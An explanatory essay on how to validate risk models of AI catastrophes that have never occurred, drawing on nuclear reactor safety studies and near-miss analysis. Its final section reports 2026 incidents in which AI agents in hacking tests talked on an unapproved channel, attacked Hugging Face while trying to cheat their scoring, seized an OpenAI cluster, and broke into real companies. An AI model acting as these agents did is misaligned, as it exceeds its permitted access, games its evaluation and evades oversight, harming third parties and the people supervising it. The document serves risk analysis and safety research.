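# Validating probability models of catastrophic AI harms that have never occurred

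## What an untested risk model claims, and what years without a catastrophe can show

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard could lead to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Engineers began building such models for missiles, airliners and nuclear plants in the 1960s, and researchers now build them for advanced AI systems. The harms they model include an epidemic that people start with an AI system's help, and a loss of human control over such a system. Neither has ever happened, so someone who puts the chance of one at 1% a year cannot defend that number by counting past cases, as an insurer can for house fires.

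Regulators still want such estimates. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model and estimate "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that it doesn't define those methods. A 2025 California law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Meanwhile, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

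Validation means gathering evidence that a model's outputs are accurate enough for a stated use. When a harm has never occurred, there are no past cases to compare with those outputs, and the most natural substitute, the absence of a catastrophe so far, is very weak evidence.

### How a risk model arrives at its number

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry that definition over to AI. They divide the modeller's work into two parts: laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and then putting a likelihood and a size on them. For a harm that people cause on purpose, the calculation usually comes down to one multiplication:

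expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × severity

In an invented example, three groups a year try to start an epidemic. Each has to obtain a pathogen (a 20% chance), grow it (5% for those who get that far) and release it effectively (10% for those who get that far). Each attempt therefore has a one in a thousand chance of success, and three attempts a year give an annual risk of about 0.3%. If such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year. If help from an AI system raises the chance of growing the pathogen from 5% to 25%, the annual risk rises to 1.5% and the expected toll to 1,500. The 0.3% risk without AI assistance is the baseline, and the increase caused by access to AI is the uplift. The steps are invented, but the two annual risks are the ones experts gave in a forecasting study of AI and epidemics.

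Modellers get their inputs from records of past events, experiments, or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Scores on tests of AI capability are also inputs, and Touzet and colleagues insist that they are never a risk model's output. In the example, a test of how well an AI system answers laboratory questions helps estimate the jump from 5% to 25%, but not how many groups try or how many people would die.

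The multiplication also assumes, without anyone having written it down as a number, that no other route to the harm exists, that the number of groups stays at three once the task becomes easier, and that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Three independent steps with a 10% chance each give 0.1% overall, but if one underlying skill decides all three, a group that passes the first will pass the rest, and the overall chance is 10%. Modelling every dependence takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five.

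### Reliable, calibrated, valid

Risk analysts distinguish reliability from validity. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) offers definitions written for discussion within the Society for Risk Analysis. An analysis is reliable to the extent that repeating it yields the same result, and valid to the extent that it describes what it sets out to describe. A result can be reliable without being valid. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on very small probabilities of very large disasters, gives the example of biologists who counted 48 human chromosomes for more than thirty years, when the right number is 46.

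In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) treat reliability as a precondition of accuracy, because if competent teams with the same information reach very different figures, most of the figures must be wrong. Comparing teams' figures can therefore refute a claim to accuracy but cannot establish one, even when the figures agree.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's example, an instrument that assigns a 40% risk of reoffending to each of a hundred released prisoners is calibrated if about forty of them reoffend. Testing calibration requires many predictions with known outcomes. A model of an unprecedented catastrophe gives only one probability a year, and every year so far has passed without the catastrophe.

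Such a probability can be "right" in more than one sense. Aven and colleagues distinguish a frequentist probability, the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation could be repeated endlessly, from a judgmental one, which expresses how strongly an assessor believes something given the assessor's knowledge. A judgmental probability of 10% means that the assessor is as unsure of the event as of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. Nobody can rerun the coming decade, so figures for AI catastrophe are mostly judgmental. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, argue that the meanings of reliability and validity depend on which kind of probability is used. One of their criteria for validity is that the numbers are close to the true risk. Another is that the assigned probabilities adequately describe the assessor's own uncertainty.

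An honest but badly informed analyst can pass the second test. A regulator who compares the number with a legal limit relies on the first, as do the people the limit protects. Rae and colleagues looked for evidence that quantitative risk assessment passes the first test in industries that have used it for decades. They concluded that the general claim that such assessments are accurate is false. They found it plausible but untested that doing the analysis makes systems safer than cheaper methods would. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, also note that there is little academic research on validity given how widely industry uses the method. The industries from which AI modellers borrowed the technique have never established its accuracy.

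### Counting the quiet years

Suppose a risk assessment predicts one accident in a million years for a plant, and the plant runs for forty years without one. Rae and colleagues call this negligible evidence that the assessment was correct. A plant with a true rate of one accident in a thousand years would also run for forty years without an accident about 96% of the time, so an assessment that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would probably look just as good.

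If no event occurs in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual rate is about 3/n. This is because an event with annual rate r has a chance of about e^(−rn) of not occurring in n years, and that chance falls to 5% when rn is close to 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. If none of 300 patients has the side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies to AI, where a lack of recorded events may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was in a position to notice.

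Ten years without an event put an upper bound of about 30% on the annual probability of a harm. This rules out alarmist estimates, since a harm with a 30% annual chance would produce no event in ten years less than 3% of the time, but it doesn't help distinguish among the estimates people actually defend. Lowering the bound to 1.5% would take 200 years without an event, and lowering it to 0.3% would take 1,000.

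Ten years without an epidemic are little help in choosing between an annual risk estimate of 0.3% and one of 1.5%. The probability of such a record is 0.997^10, or 97.0%, under the lower estimate and 0.985^10, or 86.0%, under the higher one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.13. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after that decade, put the lower one at 53%. Reaching a ratio of 20, which many people would call strong evidence, would take about 247 years without an epidemic.

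A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. An epidemic is five times as probable in any given year under the higher estimate as under the lower, so one would favour the higher estimate five to one, and it would take about 133 quiet years to cancel that evidence. But this stronger evidence would come only from the kind of catastrophe that the model was supposed to help prevent.

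Years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence because the arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, and for AI it does not. Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capability among the features that distinguish AI from older hazards. A year in which AI systems could not help anyone grow a pathogen provides little evidence about the risk in a year in which they can. Therefore, n should include only the years since the relevant capability appeared.

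Survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks when the harm would leave nobody to record it. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected in 2005 that all observers find their own planet intact, even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. The objection applies to human extinction, and so to the most extreme accounts of losing control of AI, but not to an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which would leave plenty of witnesses.

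### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues begin from a plain observation. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the probability of X is the probability that X occurs and A holds, plus the probability that X occurs and A fails. Each of these is a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition:

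P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies P(X|A) and nothing else.

Suppose a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, in which case the probability is one in a thousand. The possibility that the model is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, which is eleven times the model's own figure, and about 91% of it comes from the flawed case. Checking the model for flaws can therefore be more useful than refining its estimate. If a reviewer halves the chance of a flaw, the total falls by nearly half, but it falls by less than a tenth if the modeller gathers better data and lowers the estimate to one in ten million.

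Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific papers as a lower bound on how often serious flaws occur. One statistical estimate suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound. The analysis did overlook the point about surviving observers, and the experts missed this flaw until Tegmark and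 Bostrom noticed it, when the collider had been running for five years. The flaw did no harm, because their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year.

Such flaws, called model error, lie in a model's structure or reasoning and are distinct from uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues sort them into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew of radioactive heating, and more careful measurements would not have corrected his estimate. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. The case closest to AI risk modelling is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and a device they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. A modeller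 of AI misuse who lists the known routes to an attack could likewise leave out the most important one.

When an estimate is in the middle of the scale, an unknown flaw in the model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, as Ord and colleagues grant. Their argument raises the estimate only when the model's figure is so small that almost any alternative exceeds it. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far above one in a billion, so the correction can go either way. Suppose a model gives 0.3% a year and has an even chance of being badly wrong, which is not a harsh assumption for a young field. The overall figure is 0.9% if the risk in the flawed case is 1.5%, and 0.15% if the harm is impossible in that case. For estimates of this size, the formula mainly widens the range.

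The risk if the argument fails, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. Their formula still depends on this guess but makes it explicit, whereas the original report implicitly set it to zero. They also respond to the objection that their own argument may be flawed by applying the same method to it. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion and their correction raises it to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken, the weighted result is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

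A second argument that independently reaches the same conclusion reduces the risk from a flawed argument, because both would have to be flawed. If the one-in-a-million model and a second model each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand, and the total drops from eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million. This calculation requires the flaws to be independent. Two models that draw on the same experts, or leave out the same route to harm, may fail together nearly every time.

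### Accurate enough for what

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and records of near misses are poor. Jackson and colleagues, writing after a workshop with 22 experts, admit that a model never compared with outcomes cannot be shown to be valid. Their admission carries some weight because several of them build AI risk models themselves. Waiting for the outcomes is "precisely what the models are designed to help avoid," and the workshop did not resolve this dilemma. The paper proposes the more modest aim of giving decision-makers enough to choose reasonably under uncertainty, which makes a model's validity depend on how it is used.

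The epidemic example shows how a model can rank safeguards correctly even when it gets the level of risk wrong. With AI help, the annual risk was 1.5%. Suppose that screening by suppliers of biological material would halve the chance of obtaining a pathogen, and that a filter on the AI system would cut the chance of growing it from 25% to 10%. The model gives an annual risk of 0.75% with screening and 0.6% with the filter, so the filter reduces the risk more. Now suppose that nine groups a year make an attempt, not three as the modeller assumed. Every figure roughly triples, to 4.5% with no safeguard, 2.25% with screening and 1.8% with the filter. The filter is still the better option, because the error multiplies the risk by about the same factor in each case.

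A model's error does not cancel out when its estimate is compared with a fixed limit. One such limit is a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk at which a developer or regulator commits to act. If the threshold is 1% a year, the faulty model puts the risk below it with either safeguard, when the true risk is above it. Rae and colleagues say the error must be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. For example, if an aircraft system may fail dangerously at most once in a million flight hours, and the estimate is 0.8 in a million, the error can be at most 0.2 in a million. Participants in the workshop also stressed that a model that includes only some of the routes to harm gives a lower bound on the total risk. Showing that the risk is below a threshold requires an upper bound.

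Jackson and colleagues therefore give some weight to whether models agree on how safeguards rank. Two models may differ widely on annual damage and still agree that one safeguard is better than another, which may be all anyone needs to choose between safeguards. An error shared by all the options leaves the ranking unchanged, but an error in the one step on which a safeguard acts can reverse it. For example, if AI help actually raises the chance of growing the pathogen only from 5% to 8%, the filter has little added risk to remove, and screening ranks higher. The steps worth testing first are those where an error could change which safeguard is chosen.

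### Testing the parts

Safety engineers have had to rely on indirect checks before. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), a study of oil and gas installations, uses three: comparison with past accidents, comparison with a parallel analysis of the same plant, and review by other experts. Each has a counterpart for AI, and researchers have added other checks.

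Partial validation means testing some steps of a risk model against data when the whole model can't be tested. A near miss, an event that completed some of the steps to a catastrophe but not all, gives evidence about the steps it completed and about how often the remaining ones follow. A laboratory trial can supply an intermediate indicator, a measurable result on the path to harm that investigators can observe without the harm occurring. Jackson and colleagues favour randomized trials in which only some participants have access to an AI system, because the difference between the groups directly measures uplift for one step.

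A retrospective check compares a model's predictions with later events, or with past events that the modeller did not use. A catastrophe that has never occurred provides no such events, but smaller, related harms may. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model that covers large disasters also gives the right frequency for small ones. For AI, the small ones include everyday cybercrime and rare misbehaviour by systems already in use.

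Researchers can also test the people who supply the probabilities. A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a record of high accuracy on questions that were resolved, mostly within months or a few years. That record alone cannot show whether the skill carries over to a question about the end of the century.

Sensitivity analysis, in which modellers systematically change a model's inputs or structure to see how the output changes, needs no outside data. It can show whether an uncertain input hardly matters or the whole result depends on it, but not whether the result is true. Comparing independent estimates of the same risk by separate teams tests reliability in the strict sense. A wide spread limits how accurate any one team's estimate is likely to be, but even teams that agree may all have made the same mistake, as biologists did when they agreed that humans had 48 chromosomes.

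## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the use of near misses

US nuclear regulators had to estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident long before anyone tried to do so for AI. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that the worst accident at a power reactor could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. In this scenario, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and both the backup cooling and the containment building then failed. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the commission also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

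In 1972 the commission set out to replace the poll with a model. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then replaced the old commission, published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. About 50 US plants were running, and they had accumulated some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the rate of core melts was probably below 1.5% per reactor-year.

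### A number built from parts

Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a core melt by counting past ones, so it broke the accident down into failures of parts such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, each of which had happened often enough to have a known rate. Because the nuclear record was too short for most components, the team also used figures from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants.

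Suppose a plant loses its electricity supply from the grid. The reactor shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the normal cooling system needs grid power. An auxiliary system then has to pump in water to carry the heat away. If it fails, and the grid does not come back within about an hour, the remaining water eventually boils off and the core melts. The engineers drew such possibilities as an event tree, a diagram that starts from an initial fault and forks at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. For this one the team calculated:

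0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year

Each plant lost grid power about once every five years on average. The auxiliary system would fail in 1.5 out of 10,000 such outages, and in one case out of five, grid power would return too late to prevent a core melt. This path should therefore lead to a melt about once in 170,000 reactor-years.

The first and last of these numbers came from operating records. The team estimated the middle one with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. In one of the report's examples, safety equipment needs both alternating and direct current. If each is missing one time in 1,000, the equipment lacks power about two times in 1,000, because either loss is enough. Alternating current is lost only if the grid and the plant's own generators both fail, so the engineers multiply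 those two probabilities instead of adding them. A typical tree in the study contained about 300 basic faults and 30,000 combinations of them that would disable the system.

Much of the effort went into finding faults that were not independent. The auxiliary system would fail four times in 100,000 with the grid working, but 15 times in 100,000 with the grid down, because some of its pumps then relied on diesel generators, one of which served two reactors. Using the first figure would have understated the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of nearly four.

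Adding up the sequences gave 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for a pressurized-water reactor and 3 for a boiling-water reactor, the two types in US use. The team took the average as 5 per 100,000, a rate at which 100 reactors would average one core melt every 200 years. It thought the true rate would almost certainly not exceed 30 per 100,000. It stated an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities in its estimates of deaths and damage.

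The team also made an early attempt to test its model against a near miss. In March 1975 a fire in electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out much of the emergency cooling equipment. The team had judged fires unimportant without calculating their risk. It now used how close this fire had come to melting the core to estimate that fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. That was a fifth of the risk from all other causes and within the study's margin of error, so the team kept its original judgment. It conceded that a calculation about one fire might not apply to others.

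### The Lewis review

The report's executive summary estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear matters, complained about the summary, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers included both critics and defenders of the study. They published their conclusions in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

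The reviewers thought the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. The study had given the most complete picture available of how reactor accidents could develop and which were more likely. But the reviewers could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that its error bounds, a factor of five, were too narrow, and they declined to offer a factor of their own.

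Their most damaging example concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If each rod fails once in 10,000 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred makes all the rods fail, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, which is 500 times higher. No evidence favoured either kind of average, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind."

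They preferred an estimate based on operating experience. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system inoperable, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign operation. If plants test the system monthly, such a failure goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action about 6 times in 100,000 when needed. This was four to five times the study's figure. The failed test therefore provided a check on one part of the model even though no accident had occurred.

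The reviewers found other sources of unstated uncertainty. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, some of which lacked a safety feature that cut one of the main risks tenfold. For Browns Ferry, the team had derived a curve of valve failures over time from a single data point, the time at which several valves had failed. The reviewers were still not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human errors that start accidents added as little risk as the study implied. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

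The nuclear industry's analysts accepted only part of this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could be too low by a factor of four at most. The company had helped calculate the original figures. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites an industry finding that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. Rasmussen may have accepted more of the criticism. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

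The regulator's chairman sent Congress its response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, though in 1975 it had called the report "a soundly based and impressive work." It kept the method and still allowed staff to use the study's probabilities to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

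### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away as it would through a small break in a pipe. The emergency pumps started, but the operators concluded from a misleading gauge that the system held too much water, so they cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

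The study had pointed to this kind of accident. For the pressurized-water reactor, it estimated 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. Pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches across were the largest source, accounting for 2 of the 6. Large pipe breaks, which Brookhaven had considered in 1957, accounted for only about 0.3. The study also found that human error was an important cause of failure in many safety systems, and predicted that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, contrary to a common belief that any melt would be a disaster. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and enforcement still paid too little attention to small leaks, interrupted operation and human error.

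The same problem had appeared in a near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The fuel was unharmed because the reactor was running at 9% of full power and someone closed a second valve after about twenty minutes. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The study did less well on what operators might do. The human errors it modeled were mostly omissions, such as failing to open a valve, which it estimated would happen one time in 100 for an operator working alone and unchecked. At Three Mile Island, the operators turned down a system that was working. The study's reviewers had also missed the possibility that operators would make an accident worse by acting. They had listed its neglect of human adaptability as a reason its estimate might be too high, because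 the staff at Browns Ferry had improvised to bring the plant under control.

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, US plants of the types in the study had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's best estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number by then was 0.02, and the chance of at least one was about 2%. At the study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000, the chance was about 11%. A rate ten times the best estimate would have made exactly one core melt about eight times as probable. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely before the accident should therefore have given the higher one a probability of nearly 90% afterward.

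The accident is strong evidence against the study's best estimate, but it leaves the true rate very uncertain. With one event in 400 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 16,000 to one in 72 per reactor-year. The best estimate falls just outside that range and the study's upper bound falls well inside it, so the accident is stronger evidence against the precision of the estimate than against the method.

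Ending the count on the day of an accident also makes the estimated rate as high as it can be. US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt over the whole record of about 5,000 reactor-years would be 22%, so the one that occurred is not very surprising. But plants retrained their operators and redesigned their control rooms after 1979, so the later record partly reflects the effect of those changes.

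### Scoring the near misses

Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the regulator use the study's methods to analyse potentially serious events as they occurred. The regulator set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme for this purpose in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). In the programme, a precursor is a near miss that could have ended in core damage.

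The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Federal rules require plant owners to report certain failures and shutdowns, and a national laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year, discarding about 85%. An analyst then adjusts a computer model of the plant, descended from the 1975 event and fault trees, to match what happened. If the plant lost grid power, the analyst sets the probability of that loss to one. Equipment that failed also gets a failure probability of one, while equipment that worked keeps its ordinary failure probability, because it might have failed on another day. The analyst uses the adjusted model to calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage given what had already gone wrong.

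When equipment was broken but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If both kinds of analysis apply, the analyst uses the higher figure. An event normally qualifies as a precursor if that figure is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in 1,000, the regulator reports the event to Congress as significant.

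On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost its grid supply. The reactor shut down, and the emergency generators and auxiliary water pumps started. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 4 in a million. In the 1975 sequence, setting the probability of losing grid power to one gives 0.00015 × 0.2, or 30 in a million. Both figures come from the same kind of calculation, though they are for different plants and cover somewhat different paths to core damage.

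Adding the scores gives an expected number of accidents, and dividing that number by the reactor-years gives a rate. A thousand events that each had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage add up to one expected accident, whether or not one occurred. Precursors provide far more data than accidents do. US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, or about one per 13 reactor-years, while the 1975 study's estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The gain is limited, though, because two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk. One such event more or fewer would have changed the total substantially.

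*Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, a page by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, gives counts by size for a longer period. Of 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005, 262 scored above one in a million, 26 above one in 1,000, and three above one in ten. The three included Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, which scores one because the damage happened. Giving every other event the lowest score in its size class produces a minimum total of about 0.26 without Three Mile Island and 1.26 with it, over roughly 3,000 reactor-years.

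Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had three severe core-damage accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

| Basis of the rate | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 1975 study, best estimate | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1975 study, upper bound | 1 in 3,300 |
| US record up to Three Mile Island | 1 in 400 |
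| US precursors 1969–2005, without Three Mile Island | at least 1 in 12,000 |
| US precursors 1969–2005, with Three Mile Island | at least 1 in 2,400 |
| World record, counting accidents | 1 in 6,700 |
| World record, counting damaged reactors | 1 in 4,000 |

The worldwide accident rate lies between the study's best estimate and its upper bound. The best estimate implies an average of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and about an 8% chance of three or more. The comparison is loose, since Rasmussen's team modelled American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima is harder to reconcile with the method, because the team had concluded that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves would add little to the risk, as builders had to design plants to withstand them. In Japan, a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors.

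Later plant models often give lower figures than the 1975 study. In its report on five such models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises caution about any core-damage rate below one in 100,000 reactor-years, because the models may be incomplete.

### Whether precursors test the model that scores them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) describes scoring as mapping the failures seen in an event onto the accident sequences in a risk model. The probability of the failures that did not happen comes from the model, so any error in that probability affects the score.

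Suppose a model assumes that an auxiliary cooling system fails once in 10,000 times, when the true figure is once in 1,000. The grid fails 100 times and the auxiliary system works every time, which would happen about 90% of the time even at the true rate. The analyst scores each grid failure using the model's figure, so the total is ten times too low and appears to confirm the model. The record provides evidence of how often the grid fails, but very little of how often the auxiliary system does. If the auxiliary system does fail once, the analyst replaces the assumed probability of 1 in 10,000 with 1, and the score for that event rises ten-thousandfold. Precursors therefore test a model's failure rates well only for components that have already failed.

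The models also affect which events count as precursors. For an event that shuts down a reactor, the threshold is one in a million or the model's score for a standard loss of cooling at that plant, whichever is higher. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, the threshold was 18 in a million, so a transformer fire there in March 2024 that scored 6 in a million was not a precursor, even though it scored higher than the loss of power at South Texas.

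Critics also object to the models' assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) complains that the models assume plants always comply with safety rules, have no design faults and suffer no damage from ageing, although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. If a model has no path for such a fault, an analyst may be unable to include it.

In the programme's defence, analysts do use what they find to correct the models, including how they treat failures with a common cause and recovery by operators. Screeners can also select an event that meets none of the listed criteria if they judge from experience that it was dangerous. Since 1975, operating experience and further analysis have revealed failures that Rasmussen's team had barely recognized, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps. The most useful precursor is an event that fits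 no sequence in the model, because it exposes a missing path. The regulator's report for 2024 mentions no new kinds of component failure in the past decade, which is reassuring about the parts of a plant that fail often enough to generate reports but is little evidence about the risk from a rare flood.

The programme depends on conditions that few other industries meet. Reporting is compulsory, so a fall in the number of precursors is unlikely to be due only to less reporting. Analysts know how long every reactor has run, which they need in order to turn a count of near misses into a rate. The plants also change slowly enough for a failure in one decade to bear on the risk in the next, which is much harder to assume for AI agents. Even so, when Rasmussen's team considered how likely a meltdown would be in the year 2000 with 1,000 reactors running, it declined to multiply its figure by 1,000,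 because those reactors would not be the ones it had studied.

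## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 treated as near misses

An analyst applying the precursor method to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running software themselves, first needs a list of steps to catastrophe. A simple list for loss of human control might have five steps: an agent acts beyond what its operators intended, enters computer systems without permission, goes unnoticed long enough to extend its access, keeps running after people try to stop it, and causes catastrophic harm. For the last step, the analyst could use the threshold for catastrophic harm in SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks.

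In the summer of 2026, two developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had completed some of these steps. Each case arose during a test of hacking ability, in which the testers had switched off safeguards present in customers' versions. Nobody intended the attacks, unlike in cases of criminal or state misuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved channel. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had unsolvable exercises, and their written reasoning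 suggests that they were mainly looking for clues to how the exercises were scored so they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no tampering with its public models and datasets, but the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. From 13 to 19 July, the agents also worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

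Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. But Wijk and colleagues attribute a large drop in activity on 12 July to other causes: many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified, and the break-in had turned up little that helped with cheating. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. They repaired the affected service, testing resumed, and agents soon regained access. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a similar warning that didn't reach the people who needed it.

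### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. The company had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model broke into a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's systems. The third concluded that its target was real and stopped. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic considers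 no more severe than the others.

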